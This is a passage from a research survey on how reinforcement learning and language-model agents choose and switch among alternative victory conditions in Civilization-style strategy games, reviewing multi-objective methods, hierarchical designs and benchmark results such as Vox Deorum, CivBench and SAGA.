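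Another approach treats each objective as an agent and lets the agents vote or bargain. A Civilization player could have a military adviser and a scientific adviser who negotiate over production. Hayes and colleagues object that the resulting agreement is not guaranteed to reflect what the user wants. Two equally powerful advisers might well agree on (0.6, 0.6).

#### What separate numbers can still show

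The difficulty comes from measuring progress. If the vector instead counts wins by each route, "win by any route" is the sum of its components, so the designer doesn't need a Pareto front to find the best policy. Keeping the components separate still gives useful information.

If an attack lowers an agent's estimated chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.43, a vector estimate might show that the chance of conquest rose from 0.05 to 0.13 while the chance of a science victory fell from 0.40 to 0.30. The designer could then check whether the agent had underestimated its army or correctly predicted the harm to its research. Hayes and colleagues make the same argument using the example of a robot that breaks a vase. Separate values might show that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the family dog, whereas a single value would show only that swerving would have scored lower.

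A vector can also help a designer who wants several opponents with different styles. *AI and Wargaming* warns that weighting the parts of a score can discourage an agent from exploring strategies its designers didn't think of, and suggests looking for a range of policies that are optimal in different ways. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes EMOGI, which gives game agents one objective for performance and several for behaviour, then evolves a set of policies with different trade-offs. A Civilization designer could use this approach to produce warlike and peaceful opponents of similar strength, though it wouldn't necessarily find the policy that wins most often.

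### Utility functions for alternatives

A utility function can take forms other than a weighted sum. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes threshold utilities, which give a fixed value if an objective reaches a required level and nothing otherwise. The rule "1 if either route reaches 1" extends this idea to alternative routes to victory. It ranks every win above every failure, but it is the terminal reward in another form and gives the agent equally little to learn from.

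A graded alternative is the maximum, u = max(conquest, science). Both specialised plans then score 1, (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.6 and (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4. This fixes the first failure of the weighted sum and gives partial credit for an unfinished route. It also encourages early commitment. An agent at (0.5, 0.3) gains 0.1 from 0.1 more progress on conquest, but gains nothing from the same progress on science. The maximum doesn't fix the second failure either, because the value of a flexible position depends on what the rivals may do next, which the two progress numbers don't measure.

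Non-linear utilities also complicate learning. Standard methods choose actions by their future rewards alone, because the rewards already collected add the same amount to every option. Hayes and colleagues show that this fails when the utility is non-linear. Suppose the utility is the maximum of the conquest and science scores, and an agent at (0.6, 0) can add either (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.5) before the game ends. If it counts only future rewards, it will choose science, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. But conquest is better over the whole game, because it brings the agent's conquest score to 1 and wins, while science leaves the agent at (0.6, 0.5).

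The agent must therefore take past progress into account. This is easier in a 4X game than in many other problems because the current game state usually includes captured capitals and finished shuttle parts. Cultural progress is harder to account for because the target depends on how much culture each rival has accumulated.

#### One policy for several goals

A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired goal as an extra input. Hayes and colleagues discuss universal value function approximators, introduced in 2015, which use one network to estimate the value of a position for many goals. They regard this as a special case of multi-objective learning in which the utility function selects one goal at a time. Goal conditioning suits alternative routes to victory better than a weighted sum does, because the agent pursues one goal at a time instead of a mix such as 50% conquest and 50% science.

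Such a network could value the same Terra Nova position at 0.2 for conquest and 0.6 for science. This would address Qi and colleagues' concern that a position's value depends on the chosen strategy, because the network would be given the strategy to assume. The agent could use what it learns about founding cities and managing workers on every route, and training could request a neglected route often enough for the agent to stay good at it. But a separate value for each goal doesn't determine how the agent should play when it can win by achieving either one.

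### Solving "A or B" by taking a maximum

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for combining goals with "and", "or" and "not" without further training. The agent first learns an extended value function, which estimates the value of each action for each possible ending. Reaching any ending other than the intended one brings a large penalty, so the agent learns how to reach every ending and not just the nearest. For two tasks A and B, the rule for "or" is then

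value for "A or B" = max(value for A, value for B)

"And" takes the minimum of the tasks' values. "Not" adds the values for a task in which every ending is desirable and one in which none is, then subtracts the value for the original task. A designer could use these rules to specify an agent that wins by science or culture but not by conquest.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a grid of four rooms in which each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching a desired room's goal gives 2. If one goal is five moves away and another is ten, the total rewards for reaching them are 1.5 and 1.0. The task of reaching either goal takes the larger value, 1.5, so the agent heads for the nearer one. The researchers trained an agent on only two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. It could then solve all 16 tasks that the Boolean operations can construct from those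 two.

They also trained an agent on two tasks in a simple video game, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Without more training, it could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, and objects that were one but not the other. Learning extended values took more experience at the start than learning ordinary ones. Earlier work had shown that ordinary value functions are enough for "or" alone.

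Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, simplified the method by proving that the agent needs only two extended value functions, one for the task in which every ending is desirable and one for the task in which none is. To build a new task, the agent takes the values of the desired endings from the first and those of the remaining endings from the second. The simplified method worked as well as the original once training had converged, and it combined tasks faster.

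#### Why rivals break the rule

The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- All tasks have the same positions, actions and rules for how actions change the position.
- Each action has a certain result, with no element of chance.
- The tasks' rewards differ only at the endings.

The third assumption suits victory conditions well, because rewards for conquest and science can be identical except for which ending earns the reward. The second assumption fails in a 4X game because, even if combat involved no luck, the agent couldn't be certain what its rivals would do.

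Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that the maximum can then choose the wrong action. The smallest version of their counterexample has two endings, A and B, and three actions. A desired ending earns 1, and each action has a cost:

| Action | Result | Cost | Return if only A counts | Return if only B counts | Return if either counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
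| Second | B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | A or B, equally likely | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The third action is best when either ending will do, with a return of 0.875, but it isn't the best way to reach A or B alone. Taking the larger of the two single-goal returns gives 0.5 for the first action, 0.5 for the second and 0.375 for the third, so the combined agent rejects the third. The penalty for reaching the wrong ending would make the third action look even worse.

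A flexible opening in a 4X game is like the third action. It may be mediocre for both conquest and science but still be best for a player who will take whichever route the rivals leave open. For the same reason, an agent that used the maximum of the specialists' values in the scouting example would choose immediate conquest, at 0.40, over scouting, which neither specialist values above 0.35.

With n endings, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of desired endings, and in the worst case each set has a different best action. That makes 15 sets for Terra Nova's four victory routes and 63 for the six in Civilization VI. A designer who only wants the agent to win by any route needs just one set, the one containing every route. But the agent may have to learn that combined task directly, which would remove the method's main advantage.

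A little randomness need not make combined policies much worse. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that these policies remained optimal or very close to it in tests with random movement. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied the probability of slipping in a grid with 16 goals. Both their method and the original stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare. As slips became more common, both fell further below it, and the original method declined more sharply.

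Rivals are probably a harder case than slips. An agent can try again after slipping in a corridor, but it loses its spaceship if a rival captures its capital during the flight. If the rivals are also learning, the agent's stored values can become out of date. If the agent learned conquest against one set of rivals and science against another, the first assumption fails too.

### Several shaping signals as separate objectives

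Multi-objectivisation splits a single goal into several objectives to make it easier to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) describes a version by Brys and colleagues that uses several shaping rewards, each based on a different piece of knowledge about the task. The learner treats the resulting signals as objectives and combines them by scalarisation. The survey's objections are that weights can be hard to set and that the theory doesn't make clear how to split a problem.

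For Terra Nova, the signals could be potentials based on sacked capitals, shuttle parts, tourism and World Congress delegates. A weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential, so if it resets to zero at the end of the game, the shaping theorem guarantees that adding it leaves the goal unchanged, whatever the fixed weights. Suppose the potential is half the progress on conquest plus half the progress on science, with a reward of 1 for winning and no discounting. If both games start with no progress, a game won by conquest with no progress on science returns 1, and a game that ends without a win at 0.6 progress on each returns 0. If the weighted sum were used directly as the reward, the game without a win would score higher, 0.6 to 0.5.

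They can still slow learning. Equal weights would initially encourage the agent to progress on every route, and it would have to learn from wins and losses to finish one. Using the maximum as the potential would encourage it to finish the leading route, but it might commit too soon. Keeping the signals separate would let a designer change the weight of each one during training, for example by reducing the weight on delegates before the World Congress has met. However, the survey provides no evidence from 4X games that this would help.

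### When the other players have objectives too

With several players, the returns available to each depend on the others' policies. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. Each signal must balance moving many vehicles against treating every queue fairly, and the traffic its neighbour releases affects whether it can improve one without worsening the other. In Terra Nova, a player with a peaceful neighbour might be able to build laboratories without risking its capital, while an aggressive neighbour would force it to choose between laboratories and soldiers.

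Rădulescu and colleagues classify such problems by whether players share rewards and whether they share a utility function. Teammates in an online role-playing game may receive the same experience, money and equipment for a quest but disagree about which matters most, and so prefer different quests. Allied players who share a victory could similarly disagree if one also cared about keeping its cities and another about finishing quickly. Rivals in an ordinary 4X game have separate rewards and separate utility functions, the least cooperative combination.

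It also matters here whether averaging comes before or after applying the utility function. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) proved in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* that a game may have no Nash equilibrium if players apply non-linear utility functions to their average returns.

Suppose an attacker chooses conquest or science, a defender guards against one of them, and the attacker wins if it chooses the unguarded route. If the attacker wants to win as often as possible, both sides choose at random with equal probability in equilibrium, and the attacker wins half the time. Now suppose the attacker cares only about the higher of its long-run win rates by conquest and by science. Against a defender that guards each route half the time, the attacker has a win rate of 0.25 by each route if it mixes them evenly, but 0.5 by one route if it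 commits to it. The attacker always prefers to commit, but the defender then guards the chosen route and the attacker switches, so no pair of policies is stable.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) proves that an equilibrium exists if every player's utility is continuous and quasiconcave, which roughly means that the average of two equally good returns is never worse than either one. Utilities for balanced goals often have this property, but the maximum doesn't, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1 while their average scores 0.5. Applying the utility to each game's result before averaging avoids the problem, since every player then has one number to maximise and the ordinary theory of equilibria applies.

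Lin and colleagues studied Pareto-Nash equilibria, in which no player can improve one of its average returns without reducing another, provided the other players keep their policies fixed. They proved that these are exactly the equilibria that result from rewarding each player with some weighted sum of its objectives, with every weight above zero, so existing methods for ordinary games can find them. The result applies when policies can be randomised and players are judged by average returns, so it doesn't justify using a weighted sum of progress as the reward. For example, a player who always ends at (0.6, 0.6) can be part of a Pareto-Nash equilibrium without ever winning a game.

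### Benchmarks and recent tests

MOMAland is the first standard collection of environments with both several agents and several objectives. Its 13 environments include drones that surround a target, walkers that carry a package together and drivers who choose routes through a road network. In three of the board games, the objectives relate to winning in different ways:

| Environment | Objectives | How they relate to winning |
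|---|---|---|
| MO-Breakthrough | Winning, and optionally winning quickly, capturing pieces and keeping one's own | Additions to one victory condition |
| MO-Connect4 | Winning, winning quickly, and optionally having more tokens than the opponent in each column | Additions to one victory condition |
| MO-Ingenious | Points in each colour | Under the original rules, the player with the highest minimum across colours wins |

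None of the 13 environments offers several alternative ways to win. Ingenious is almost the opposite of a 4X game in this respect, because winning requires a player not to neglect any colour. Its natural utility is therefore the lowest colour score, whereas a Civilization player can win by pursuing one route and neglecting the others.

The collection's example algorithms were also built for other problems. Felten and colleagues trained teams of walkers with 20 different weightings of speed and stability, and in the run they show, only four of the resulting policies were on the Pareto front. In a traffic network with 4,200 drivers, agents rewarded only for shorter travel times settled at an average of 18. When tolls had at least half the weight, the average fell to 15 because fewer drivers crowded onto the same road. A second objective can therefore help selfish agents reach a better result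 for everyone, but unlike a second victory condition, a toll is a cost that drivers trade against time.

The example algorithms for players with individual rewards assume that utility is a weighted sum. Felten and colleagues list methods for individual rewards with unknown utilities as an open challenge, along with the effects of non-linear utilities in games that last more than one move.

Most newer work still studies agents that cooperate. Examples are *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes tests in simulated driving, and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lin and colleagues cover players with conflicting interests, but their learning algorithms assume that a program can compute an exact equilibrium for each game, which is unrealistic for games as large as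 Freeciv.

No published experiment appears to have tested a multi-objective method in a game with several victory conditions. McInroe's account of earlier learning agents for Civilization includes no such experiment, and the Freeciv agents described above all learned from single-number rewards. A useful test would train two Terra Nova agents on the same reward for winning, one with a single value estimate and one with a separate estimate for each victory condition, and compare how often each agent won and by which conditions.

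## Can an agent choose its route first and learn to play it second?

An agent can divide the problem between two levels. An upper level picks a victory target, such as science, and a lower level plays towards it for a number of turns. The upper level then examines the new position and either keeps the target or changes it. In symbols, the upper level has a policy μ (mu) that chooses a target g from the position s, and the lower level has a policy π that chooses each action a from the position and the target:

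upper level: μ(g | s)

lower level: π(a | s, g)

Each level can have its own reward. The upper level can receive 1 for a win by any route and 0 otherwise, while the lower level receives intermediate rewards for progress on its current target, such as captured capitals for conquest or tourism for culture. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many World Congress delegates are worth as much as a captured capital, because no single reward includes both.

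The upper level also has far fewer decisions to learn from, only 30 in a 300-turn game if it decides every ten turns. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a victory at the end has a weight of about 0.74 at the start, whereas its weight was almost zero when the same factor applied to every action.

The upper level's value for a target should be the chance of winning by any route, not just the targeted one, if the agent pursues that target until the next decision and then chooses again. This value can reflect the benefit of keeping options open. But the upper level can choose only among the kinds of play that the lower level offers. In the earlier scouting example, an upper level limited to immediate conquest or immediate science would win at most 40% of its games. For the agent to reach 60%, a designer would have to add scouting as a third choice.

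### When to switch

An agent that splits the decision must still decide when to change its target. Suppose conquest and science each give a player a 30% chance of winning, but the upper level's estimate of each chance has a standard error of 0.05, with independent errors at every decision. If the agent always follows the higher estimate, it changes target at about half of its 29 opportunities and may well finish neither an army nor a spaceship.

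If the agent switches only when the other estimate is at least 0.10 higher, it changes target about twice a game. This threshold also delays useful switches. When the other route really is better by 0.08, the agent has only a 39% chance of switching to it at a given decision, compared with 87% for an agent that switches whenever the other estimate is higher. An upper level trained on wins could learn the drawbacks of switching for itself, as long as its description of the position includes how much progress it would abandon.

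The lower level's reward can also leave out something important. If it covers only shuttle parts, the lower level isn't rewarded for garrisoning the capital, although losing the capital would destroy the ship. And if both levels learn at once, one route's early lead can become permanent again. If the lower level is bad at science, the upper level will stop choosing science, and the lower level will then get no practice at it. A designer could prevent this by assigning targets at random in some training games.

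### Learning to choose among ready-made players

In *High-level Reinforcement Learning in Strategy Games*, Amato and Shani (2010) trained an agent only to choose which style of play to follow in Civilization IV. The game comes with computer players modelled on historical leaders, each with a different style. Genghis Khan seeks war, for example, while Gandhi tries to win through culture or diplomacy. Every ten turns, the agent chose Genghis Khan, Gandhi, George Washington or Frederick II, and the game's own program then played in that leader's style.

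The agent saw four features of the position: the differences between the two players in population, land and military power, and the share of land still unoccupied. Each feature had three levels, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. With four leaders to choose from, the agent had only 324 values to learn, and a game contained at most 46 decisions. Amato and Shani kept the problem small because a person playing against the agent wouldn't wait hundreds of games for it to improve.

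One of their methods was Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for choosing leader a in position s. After each choice, it moves the value towards what the agent has just observed:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward after ten turns, s′ is the new position, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best leader there, and α (alpha) sets how far the value moves. Suppose the value for Gandhi is 40, the reward is 60 and the best value in the next position is 50. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value for Gandhi rises to 40 + 0.1 × (60 + 45 − 40) = 46.5. A second method, Dyna-Q, also learned a model of how positions change and trained on steps simulated with that model, so that it needed fewer real games.

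Amato and Shani report that their learning agent outperformed the ready-made players after a small number of games against a fixed opponent. Choosing among existing styles can therefore be easy to learn, even in a game with an enormous number of possible actions. They assumed a fixed opponent because people often keep to one strategy until it fails. The agent would have to learn again if its opponent changed.

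Their upper level, however, was rewarded at each decision for its lead over the opponent in total score, not for winning. Without discounting, an agent that leads by 20 points at each of 40 decisions and then loses to a spaceship collects 800 points, while one that trails by 5 points throughout and wins by culture collects −200. Amato and Shani acknowledged that a player can lose with the higher score but considered the score a good guide to the result. The four features also contain nothing about spaceships, culture or votes, so the agent couldn't learn to switch in response to a rival nearing one of those victories.

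### Studies that removed the choice

Other researchers avoided the problem of choosing a route by allowing only one. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2012) describes an agent that learned to play Civilization II with help from the official manual. Before acting, the agent simulated games from its current position and used the results to learn which actions worked and which sentences of the manual applied. For example, it could connect advice about building cities near rivers with the rivers on its map.

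The agent won over 65% of full-length games against the built-in computer player, 34 percentage points more than a version without the manual. But McInroe notes that the 2011 version of this work limited the game to one victory condition. Reading the manual helped the agent play towards a known goal, and the agent didn't have to choose which kind of victory to pursue.

The same seems true of the Unciv experiments in which agents based on GPT-3.5 negotiated alliances. Wang and colleagues describe science, diplomacy and conquest as routes to victory in Unciv, but according to *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the rules used in that study allowed victory only by conquest. The simplification is reasonable for a study of negotiation, but an alliance may be worth more or less when an ally can also win by building a spaceship.

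### Language models as strategists

*Vox Deorum* applied the two-level design to Civilization V with every victory condition available. The system comes from the research group that later built the Civilization V *CivBench*. After each of its turns, the language model at the upper level read a written summary of the game and set a victory target, priorities for the economy and the army, the next technology and policy, and a diplomatic style. The rule-based computer player from the Vox Populi modification then moved the units and ran the cities.

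This division saves much computation, because a player in the middle of a game may have about 10 cities and 50 units. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a complete game cost about $0.86 and each turn took roughly 15 seconds. The strategist received only the current position, the previous turn's events, and its own last decision with the reasons for it.

Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete four-player games, in which the rule-based player always controlled three of the four civilizations. Strategy for the fourth was set by GPT-OSS-120B in 983 games, by the open-weight model GLM-4.6 in 425, and by the rule-based player in the remaining 919. The table shows how the language models differed from the rule-based strategist, after adjusting for the civilizations' strengths.

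| Difference from the rule-based strategist, in percentage points | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | −2.7 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Time spent targeting domination | +44.2 | +11.5 |
| Time spent targeting culture | −3.6 | +15.6 |
| Time spent targeting diplomacy | −16.2 | −11.9 |
| Time spent targeting science | −24.5 | −15.2 |
| Share of victories by domination | +31.5 | +7.1 (not significant) |
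| Share of victories by culture | −23.2 | −9.7 (not significant) |

The win rates were not significantly different, but the reported p-values imply that either model's true win rate could be about 6.5 percentage points below the rule-based strategist's. That would be a substantial gap in a game where four equal players each win 25% of the time.

GPT-OSS-120B won by domination much more often than the rule-based strategist did, as its choice of target would suggest. GLM-4.6's results are harder to explain, because it spent more time targeting culture, yet the share of its victories that came from culture was, if anything, lower. Choosing a target evidently doesn't guarantee progress towards it. Most of the strategist's decisions only changed numerical weights in the rule-based player's search, for instance to make it more likely to attack or build up its defences.

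The strategist also couldn't declare war or propose a treaty. It could only make the rule-based player more or less inclined to do either, and might end up in a war it hadn't prepared for. The researchers also describe cases of wishful thinking, in which a language model chose a strategy called "WinningWars" while losing a war and collapsed faster as a result.

Every player used the same lower level, so equal win rates could mean that strategy matters little and the rule-based player's handling of cities and units decides most games. The later Civilization V *CivBench* provides some evidence against this. Its deliberately weak player had the same lower level but mostly random or default strategic settings. It received an Elo rating of 1,339, compared with 1,500 for the full rule-based player, which means the full player should do better in about 72% of comparisons. The upper level as a whole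 therefore matters, although this test doesn't isolate the choice of victory target.

### Which routes language models prefer

CivBench tested each of seven language models in two setups. The model read either the full game report or a summary in which GPT-OSS-120B had condensed much of the detail into briefings on the military, the economy and diplomacy. Only four of the 14 combinations were statistically level with the rule-based strategist, and none was clearly better overall.

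The models strongly preferred different routes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65.0% of its time targeting science with the full report and 77.6% with briefings. MiniMax-M2.5 spent 36–42% of its time on culture and about 33% on domination. DeepSeek-V3.2 spent 27.4% of its time on diplomacy with the full report but 46.7% with briefings, so how a strategist receives information can change which route it chooses.

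These preferences may carry over poorly between experiments. GPT-OSS-120B favoured domination in *Vox Deorum*, but the version with briefings spent 51.7% of its time in CivBench targeting diplomacy, more than any other language model. CivBench used eight players instead of four, gave the strategist more controls and presented the game differently. Any of these changes could have caused the shift, so the model's preference for conquest cannot be assumed to be a fixed trait.

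A model also did not always favour the target it seemed best at. With the full report, MiniMax-M2.5 most often chose culture, but its rating was highest in the 15 games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. The researchers give this rating as 1,713 in one place and 1,660 in another, both well above the rule-based player's 1,500. But the model may have pursued diplomacy mainly when its position already suited that route, for example when it had many city-state allies. So the higher rating doesn't show that MiniMax-M2.5 would have done better by choosing diplomacy more often.

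#### When rivals choose the same route

A good target for one player can become a poor one if a rival chooses it too. Chen and colleagues found that both versions of Sonnet 4.5 committed heavily to science in nearly 90% of their 28 games, and concluded that the two lowered each other's chances. This is plausible, because only one player can finish the spaceship first. But both versions played in all 28 games, so the researchers had no games with a single Sonnet player for comparison.

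An upper level needs to consider its rivals' targets. For example, suppose two similar players can each choose science or diplomacy. Science gives a player a 30% chance of winning if only that player pursues it, and gives each player 15% if both do. Diplomacy gives a 20% chance whatever the other player chooses.

| Targets of the two players | First player's chance | Second player's chance |
|---|---|---|
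| Science, science | 15% | 15% |
| Science, diplomacy | 30% | 20% |
| Diplomacy, diplomacy | 20% | 20% |

Two identical agents that always prefer science each win 15% of the time. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses science two thirds of the time and wins 20%. If one can see that the other has committed to science, it can choose diplomacy, and the pair averages 25%. An upper level trained against opponents that rarely build spaceships wouldn't learn to do this. Its estimate of the win rate for science would be close to 30%, which is too high against a copy of itself.

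#### Switching when behind

After the first 25 turns, most of the language models changed their victory target between two and six times per game, compared with about 19.6 times for the rule-based strategist. *Vox Deorum* found the same difference with what appears to be a broader count of strategy changes: 51.6 per 100 turns for the rule-based strategist, 34.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 13.9 for GLM-4.6. The researchers call this infrequent switching "stubbornness".

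Switching targets less often isn't clearly a weakness. The rule-based strategist switched far more often and was at least as strong as most of the language models, but it differed from them in many other ways. Greater commitment didn't clearly help either. Sonnet 4.5 spent more time on science when it had briefings, and its rating fell from 1,497 to 1,398, but the briefings could have harmed its play in other ways.

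Most switches happened when the player's estimated chance of winning was well below one in eight, the average in an eight-player game. The language models thus seemed to change plans because they were losing, rather than because a better opportunity had appeared. By then a player may have too little time or production left to complete another route.

Using one in eight as the baseline makes this pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. If one player has a 50% chance of winning, the other seven average about 7%, so most players are below one in eight even on turns when nobody changes plans. A fairer test would compare each switch with other turns from the same player's games. The researchers suggest going further by replaying saved positions to compare how different strategists respond.

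### Failing to notice a rival's victory

An upper level can switch routes in time only if it knows how close its rivals are to winning. The separate *CivBench* for Civilization VI tests this unusually directly, because its agents see a rival's progress only if they ask for it. Andrews and colleagues gave the agents 76 tools, one of which reports progress on all six victory conditions. The agents also controlled their own cities and units, so one language model had to choose a route and play it.

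The agents won three of their 23 games, all by science. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, while GPT-5.4 lost all eight of its games and Kimi-K2.5 lost its only one. Four of the losses came in a scenario that allowed only military victory, so the agents could choose a route only in the other 19 games. The differences between the models are too small to rank them.

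The agents checked victory progress only every 30–75 turns, instead of every 20 as recommended, and model averages ranged from 3.7 to 10 checks per game. They didn't check this or other strategic information more often as the game approached its end. In eight of the 20 defeats, the agent didn't check victory progress in the last 20 turns.

An agent that never checks can't decide to switch, but Andrews and colleagues don't claim that more checks would have prevented these defeats. In the other 12, the agent checked and still lost. Twenty turns may be too few to build an army and reach a distant capital, or the agent may have known about the danger but had no good response.

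Infrequent checks might also explain why all three wins were science victories. An agent that mostly attends to its own cities may find science easier, because the requirements for a science victory, unlike those for a culture victory, don't depend on what rivals do. This is a guess based on only three wins.

The same games show a gap between choosing a plan and carrying it out. Each turn, the agents wrote down what they intended to do over the next five to ten turns. The researchers followed up 142 of these commitments, such as founding a second city. After 20 turns, the agents had fully carried out 54%, partly carried out 18% and not carried out 27%. Some of the unfulfilled commitments may have been sensible changes of plan, which the measure can't distinguish from neglect. If the agents neglected many of them, even a well-chosen victory target would have had limited effect on what the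 agents did.

### Reviewing goals on a schedule

*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds regular plan reviews into an agent for the Freeciv environment CivRealm. Every six turns, a language model classifies each previous goal as succeeded, failed or still in progress. It then sets a general posture (expansion, consolidation, offence or survival) and a few goals with deadlines, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

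A planner turns these goals into separate orders for cities, civilian units, the army and the government. Six specialist controllers choose the actions, all using the same language model with different instructions. The research and diplomacy controllers follow the six-turn goals directly. This separation is meant to keep an emergency from affecting every decision. If an enemy army approaches, the planner can change the military orders while the cities continue to build granaries.

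Some events trigger an immediate review: enemy troops appearing within four tiles of a city, the loss of a city, and first contact with another player. After one of these reviews, the system waits at least five turns before allowing another. The schedule prevents constant switching, while these exceptions let the agent respond quickly. None of the triggers concerns a rival's progress towards victory. A designer could add one for a rival's spaceship launch, which would address the missed warnings in Civilization VI.

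SAGA had the highest average final score among six language-model systems on CivRealm. Its clearest advantage was in city development, where it was significantly ahead of all five others. Jin and colleagues report that the other five consistently built too many military units, much as CivRealm's reinforcement learning agent had. SAGA also wrote a review after each game and used the lessons in the next one. It scored higher in its fifth game than in its first on all four maps tested.

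These results support separating long-term goals from immediate decisions, but they provide little evidence about choosing a route to victory, because a posture such as expansion can serve conquest, science or culture equally well. The researchers also judged the system by its final score, which in Freeciv includes no points for an unfinished spaceship.

### Prompted agents and newer models

The language models in all these experiments followed written instructions, and none had been trained by reward on the game it was playing. Between games, *SAGA* changed the text given to the model, but not the model itself. The experiments therefore show how a general-purpose model behaves when asked to choose a route, but not what an upper level could learn from thousands of wins and losses. Amato and Shani's agent did learn its choices from a reward, but its lower level was fixed and its reward was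 the score.

Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the rule-based lower level with reinforcement learning agents that a language model could direct. These agents could practise each route with a reward suited to it, and the language model could choose a route without controlling every unit. Training the agents would still require many long games, and the language model would need reliable information about which routes each agent played well.

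Stronger language models have also appeared since these experiments. The Civilization VI games used models from April 2026, and the *Vox Deorum* games used models from 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, reports that models have improved markedly at Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which players build a deck of cards and make decisions each turn. Early models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human player and have occasionally matched the best. However, Earthborne Rangers isn't a 4X game, so this progress may not extend to choosing between victory conditions.
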